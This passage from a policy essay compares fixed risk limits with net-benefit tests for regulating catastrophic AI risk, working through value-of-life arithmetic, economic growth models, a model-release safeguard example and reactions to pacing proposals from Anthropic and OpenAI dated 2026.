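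Some of the decisions behind such a threshold are easier to check than the final probability. An auditor can confirm that a developer chose its limit and baseline before testing the model, ran the required tests and installed the safeguards assumed in the calculation. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the resulting risk is acceptable. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97 percent thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or deployment when it crosses a threshold.

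## Would a net-benefit test cap AI risk better than a limit?

An analyst applying a net-benefit test to a small chance of a vast loss multiplies the loss by its probability and compares the result with the benefits. At the Department of Transportation's 2024 figure of $13.7 million per statistical life, the loss of all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would cost about $4.7 quadrillion. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of that loss has an expected cost of about $470 billion a year, or roughly 1.5 percent of the country's yearly output of about $30 trillion.

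The risk passes the net-benefit test if AI's yearly benefits exceed $470 billion. The Corps' societal limit, extended to 340 million deaths, would allow a yearly chance of only about 1 in 340 billion, which is 34 million times lower. The highest risk allowed under the net-benefit test rises with the benefits.

| AI's yearly benefits | Highest yearly risk that passes | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years at that risk |
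|---|---|---|
| $470 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| $3 trillion | 1 in 1,600 | 3% |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 470 | 10% |
| $30 trillion | 1 in 155 | 28% |

These are break-even figures. The federal rule favors the option with the largest net benefits, so a developer would also have to adopt every safeguard worth more than it costs. Halving a 1 in 10,000 risk would be worth about $235 billion a year, which could justify very expensive safeguards.

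The calculation also leaves out the 96 percent of people who live outside the United States. If an analyst used the same value per life for all 8.2 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would cost about $11 trillion a year.

### Does the value of a statistical life stretch this far?

The value of a statistical life reflects small individual risks. A 1 in 10,000 risk is still small for each person, so $1,370 a year is a believable price for avoiding it. At a risk of 1 in 100, the price would be $137,000 a year, which is more than the average American produces and so no longer reflects what people could pay.

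A bigger problem is that everyone would die at once. Someone who pays extra for a safer car expects her children, her friends and her country to outlive her, so her choice reveals little about what she would pay to save everyone she knows and allow future generations to exist. The $4.7 quadrillion is therefore probably too low for anyone who cares about more than their own survival.

Treating the catastrophe as a loss of income would understate it even more. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* points out that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5 percent chance of dying than to avoid a 5 percent drop in consumption. People can absorb a 5 percent loss of income by giving up the things they value least, but they lose everything if they die.

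The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more basic objection in the debate over climate change. His "Dismal Theorem", as Bailey describes it in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, holds that some consequences would be so disastrous, however unlikely, that cost-benefit analysis should not apply. The analysis can fail when the harm grows as fast as its probability shrinks. If a loss twice as large is always half as likely, each doubling adds the same amount to the expected loss, so the total has no limit.

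William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that Weitzman's result depends on assuming societies are so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited sums. The US calculation avoids an infinite answer because it puts a finite price on a finite number of lives. But the answer depends heavily on that price, which nobody derived from choices about extinction.

### What economic models recommend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. The answer depends on how much people value extra income when they are already rich. In a simple version of the problem, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the income gained so far. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's income.

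If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should keep AI running until

10% × 1 = 1% × (6 + ln m)

where m is the final income as a multiple of the starting income. The left side is the yearly gain from growth, and the right side is the yearly expected loss from extinction. The solution is an m of about 55, which takes 40 years to reach. By then there is a one in three chance that everyone has died.

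If a given percentage raise instead matters only half as much once income has doubled, society should stop after about four and a half years, with incomes up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about well-being that is hard to test.

*‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarizes Jones's paper for non-economists, adds two possibilities to the model. Society can pause deployment to work on safety, and the economy can grow without advanced AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because refusing it no longer means giving up growth forever.

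In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5 percent of GDP a year, if the spending is effective enough. In the full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States) is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no value.

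Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At the standard value of $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, which is about a third of today's annual output per person and much more than the country gave up. Lost output does not measure the most people would have paid, but the gap is a reason to doubt that voters would support spending as much on AI safety as the formula implies.

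According to Jones, many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at 0.3 percent or more. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a 0.3 percent risk would cost the United States about $1.4 trillion a year. AI would pass the net-benefit test if its annual benefits were greater than about 5 percent of GDP, which is high but not implausible.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They contrast this with an argument from longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the distant future. That argument would justify reducing existential risk even if doing so placed extreme burdens on people alive today, and they conclude that democratic governments can't use it as a guide.

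*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* gives longtermism a secondary role. It argues that governments should fund projects aimed mainly at humanity's long-term prospects if people today are willing to pay for them. This makes the net-benefit test stricter than current policy, but it doesn't set a fixed cap on risk.

Other models deal with the speed of adoption. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who find that gradual adoption may be best when a technology's harms are uncertain and its users don't bear all of them. The paper also argues that models which count only consumption, total well-being or survival leave out much of what would make life good after advanced AI. For example, an outcome in which people survived and grew rich but lost control over how they are governed would count as a success in a standard growth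 model.

### The two rules compared

| | Fixed limit | Net-benefit test |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on risk | The same whatever the benefits | Rises with the benefits |
| What a regulator must estimate | The probability of disasters of each size | The same, plus the benefits and a price for each harm |
| Lives AI may save | Do not count | Offset expected deaths |
| Who gains and who bears the risk | Gains to some people cannot justify exceeding the limit for others | Only the totals matter |
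| Delay | Has no cost | Costs whatever benefits people lose by waiting |

The net-benefit test requires more estimates than the limit, but they can be much rougher. If AI's benefits were $1 trillion a year, a regulator would need to know whether the yearly risk was above or below about 1 in 4,700. Experts disagree widely about that, but evidence could at least change their opinions, whereas no evidence could show whether the risk was above or below the limit of 1 in 340 billion.

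Lives saved by AI could change the result more than money could. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 3.1 million Americans die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 310,000 deaths. That equals the expected deaths from a 1 in 1,100 chance of losing the whole US population, so by this count the delay would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that.

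A regulator using only a fixed limit would ignore those 310,000 people. That is hard to defend if the cures are likely and the delay does little for safety. But many of the patients would be old, so an analyst who counted years of life would estimate less harm from delay. The cures might also come from AI systems that pose no extinction risk.

The companies that decide how much risk to take would bear very little of the loss. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than about $1 trillion in damages, so a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe costs its shareholders at most $100 million a year, compared with $470 billion for the country. A regulator running a net-benefit test would count the whole loss, but a company doing its own calculation would count only a small fraction of it.

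Unlike most delays, a catastrophe is also irreversible. An analyst can include this in a net-benefit test by treating "wait and learn" as a separate option. Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $300 billion in harm. Releasing it now passes the test, with an expected net benefit of $10 billion. But if a six-month study would reveal any such flaw, and the delay cost $2 billion, waiting would have an expected net benefit of $34 billion. A regulator who considered only "release" and "don't release" would wrongly release the model now.

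Some people doubt that a delay is reversible. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, which would be hard to restart after a pause. On that view, never developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is worse than a moderate existential risk. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a permanent stop unlikely because people would not forget about something so valuable. For a pause of months or a few years, Grace's case is stronger, because the knowledge and most of the computers would remain even if investment collapsed.

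Under a net-benefit test, a developer could exaggerate the benefits as well as understate the risk. If it persuaded a regulator that AI was worth $10 trillion a year, a 1 in 500 yearly chance of losing everyone would pass. Exaggerating the benefits wouldn't help under a fixed limit, but developers would have a stronger reason to understate the risk, because nothing else could get their models approved.

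Competition between AI developers causes problems for both rules. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Suppose ten companies together create a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk. If one stopped, its customers would move to the other nine and the total risk would hardly change. A regulator who tested each company separately would therefore find almost no cost to set against its benefits. All ten could pass the net-benefit test, even though the total risk would cost $4.7 trillion a year. A limit on each company would avoid this, but if only one country enforced it, the work might move to a country with weaker safeguards.

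### Combining a limit with a cost test

A regulator could keep a fixed limit and apply ALARP below it, as the dam agencies do. Or it could choose the option with the largest net benefits among those that don't exceed a risk ceiling. Both designs need a numerical limit. The dam line gives 1 in a billion for a million deaths, which is too low to verify, so the example below uses 1 in a million, the lowest value in Reclamation's guideline.

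Suppose a company wants to release a model that would bring $10 billion in benefits a year, but that terrorists might use to kill a million people. The company can filter dangerous requests, restrict the advanced biology features to vetted scientists, and pay people to review suspicious conversations.

| Option | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths a year | Yearly cost of added safeguards | Net benefit a year |
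|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | None | $9.86 billion |
| Filter and vetting | 1 in 2 million | 0.5 | $200 million | $9.79 billion |
| Filter, vetting and human review | 1 in 20 million | 0.05 | $230 million | $9.77 billion |

A net-benefit test alone favors releasing the model with only the filter. Vetting would prevent 9.5 expected deaths a year, worth $130 million, but would cost $200 million.

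Adding a ceiling of 1 in a million rules out that option, so the company would have to vet users. It could still skip human review, which costs $30 million and prevents deaths valued at about $6 million. Under ALARP, it would probably need the review too. The review costs about five times its benefit, and under the Australian dam ratings, the case for reducing a risk this close to the limit becomes poor only when that ratio reaches about nine.

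The unmodified dam line would prohibit all three options. Even with every safeguard, the risk would be 50 times the limit, so the public would lose almost $10 billion a year in benefits to avoid 0.05 expected deaths. Few people who trusted the estimate would consider that reasonable.

But suppose every risk estimate is 100 times too low. With only the filter, the model would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year, and the harm would exceed the benefits. A net-benefit test using the correct numbers would favor all the safeguards but still allow the release. Either combined design would block the release, because even the safest option would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of the attack, five times the ceiling.

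The ceiling therefore matters most when the regulator has reason to distrust the estimates. If the company had to show that even a pessimistic estimate was below 1 in a million, it would need much better evidence or stronger safeguards before release. If the regulator used the best estimate instead, the company could release the model with vetting or human review, and an error of this size would go unnoticed until something went wrong.

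The two combined designs also differ for products of little value. Suppose the model brought only $5 million in benefits a year and caused 0.5 expected deaths, valued at about $7 million. It would fail the net-benefit test even though it was below the ceiling. ALARP would reject it only if the regulator counted not releasing the model as a possible safety measure.

### The proposals of November 2026

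*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the most advanced AI companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop future ones. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), models above certain capability thresholds could go ahead only with matching gains in safety and security.

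The essay combines parts of both approaches. Amodei argues that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and he rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of disaster for society to weigh against the benefits. This resembles ALARP, which emphasizes reducing risk through good practice. The government could also block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", which is the language of a tolerable-risk limit. But Amodei opposes a general pause partly because of AI's benefits, which is a cost-benefit argument about the technology as a whole.

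With no numerical limit to apply, an agency deciding on the release in the example would have to judge for itself whether a 1 in 2 million chance of a million deaths was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects disputes over such judgments to be unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to make them, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

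The waiting period is easier to justify with a net-benefit test than with a limit. If AI were worth $3 trillion a year and a 90-day wait eliminated all its benefits for that time, the wait would cost $740 billion. It would pass the test if it reduced the total chance of losing the US population by more than 1 in 6,300. The actual cost would be much lower, since people could keep using existing models. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

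Several critics doubt that these measures would make the risk acceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, ALARP without a firm limit would let a company follow the best available practice and still impose an intolerable risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

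Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to making a company's progress depend on whether auditors accept its safety argument. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve weak cases. A rule about deployment also does not stop anyone from stealing a model before its release. Westover adds that this approach could instead pause development for too long.

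The alternative is to limit something easier to measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want independent auditors to check how much computing power companies use for research on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself. Like a design standard for dams, such a cap can be checked directly, but it would restrict both safe and dangerous research.

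Another critic, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection. It would be strong against a law covering every model.

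Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Anthropic for adopting a waiting period of only 14 days, as an experiment, and for being willing to wait longer only if its competitors do too. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. A supporter of a strict limit would agree, but a cost-benefit analyst would first ask whether the rivals would continue anyway.

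On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). This approach puts more of the burden of proof on developers than a net-benefit test would. But Parekh notes that the proposal includes no government role or enforcement, so developers would decide whether their own proof was good enough.
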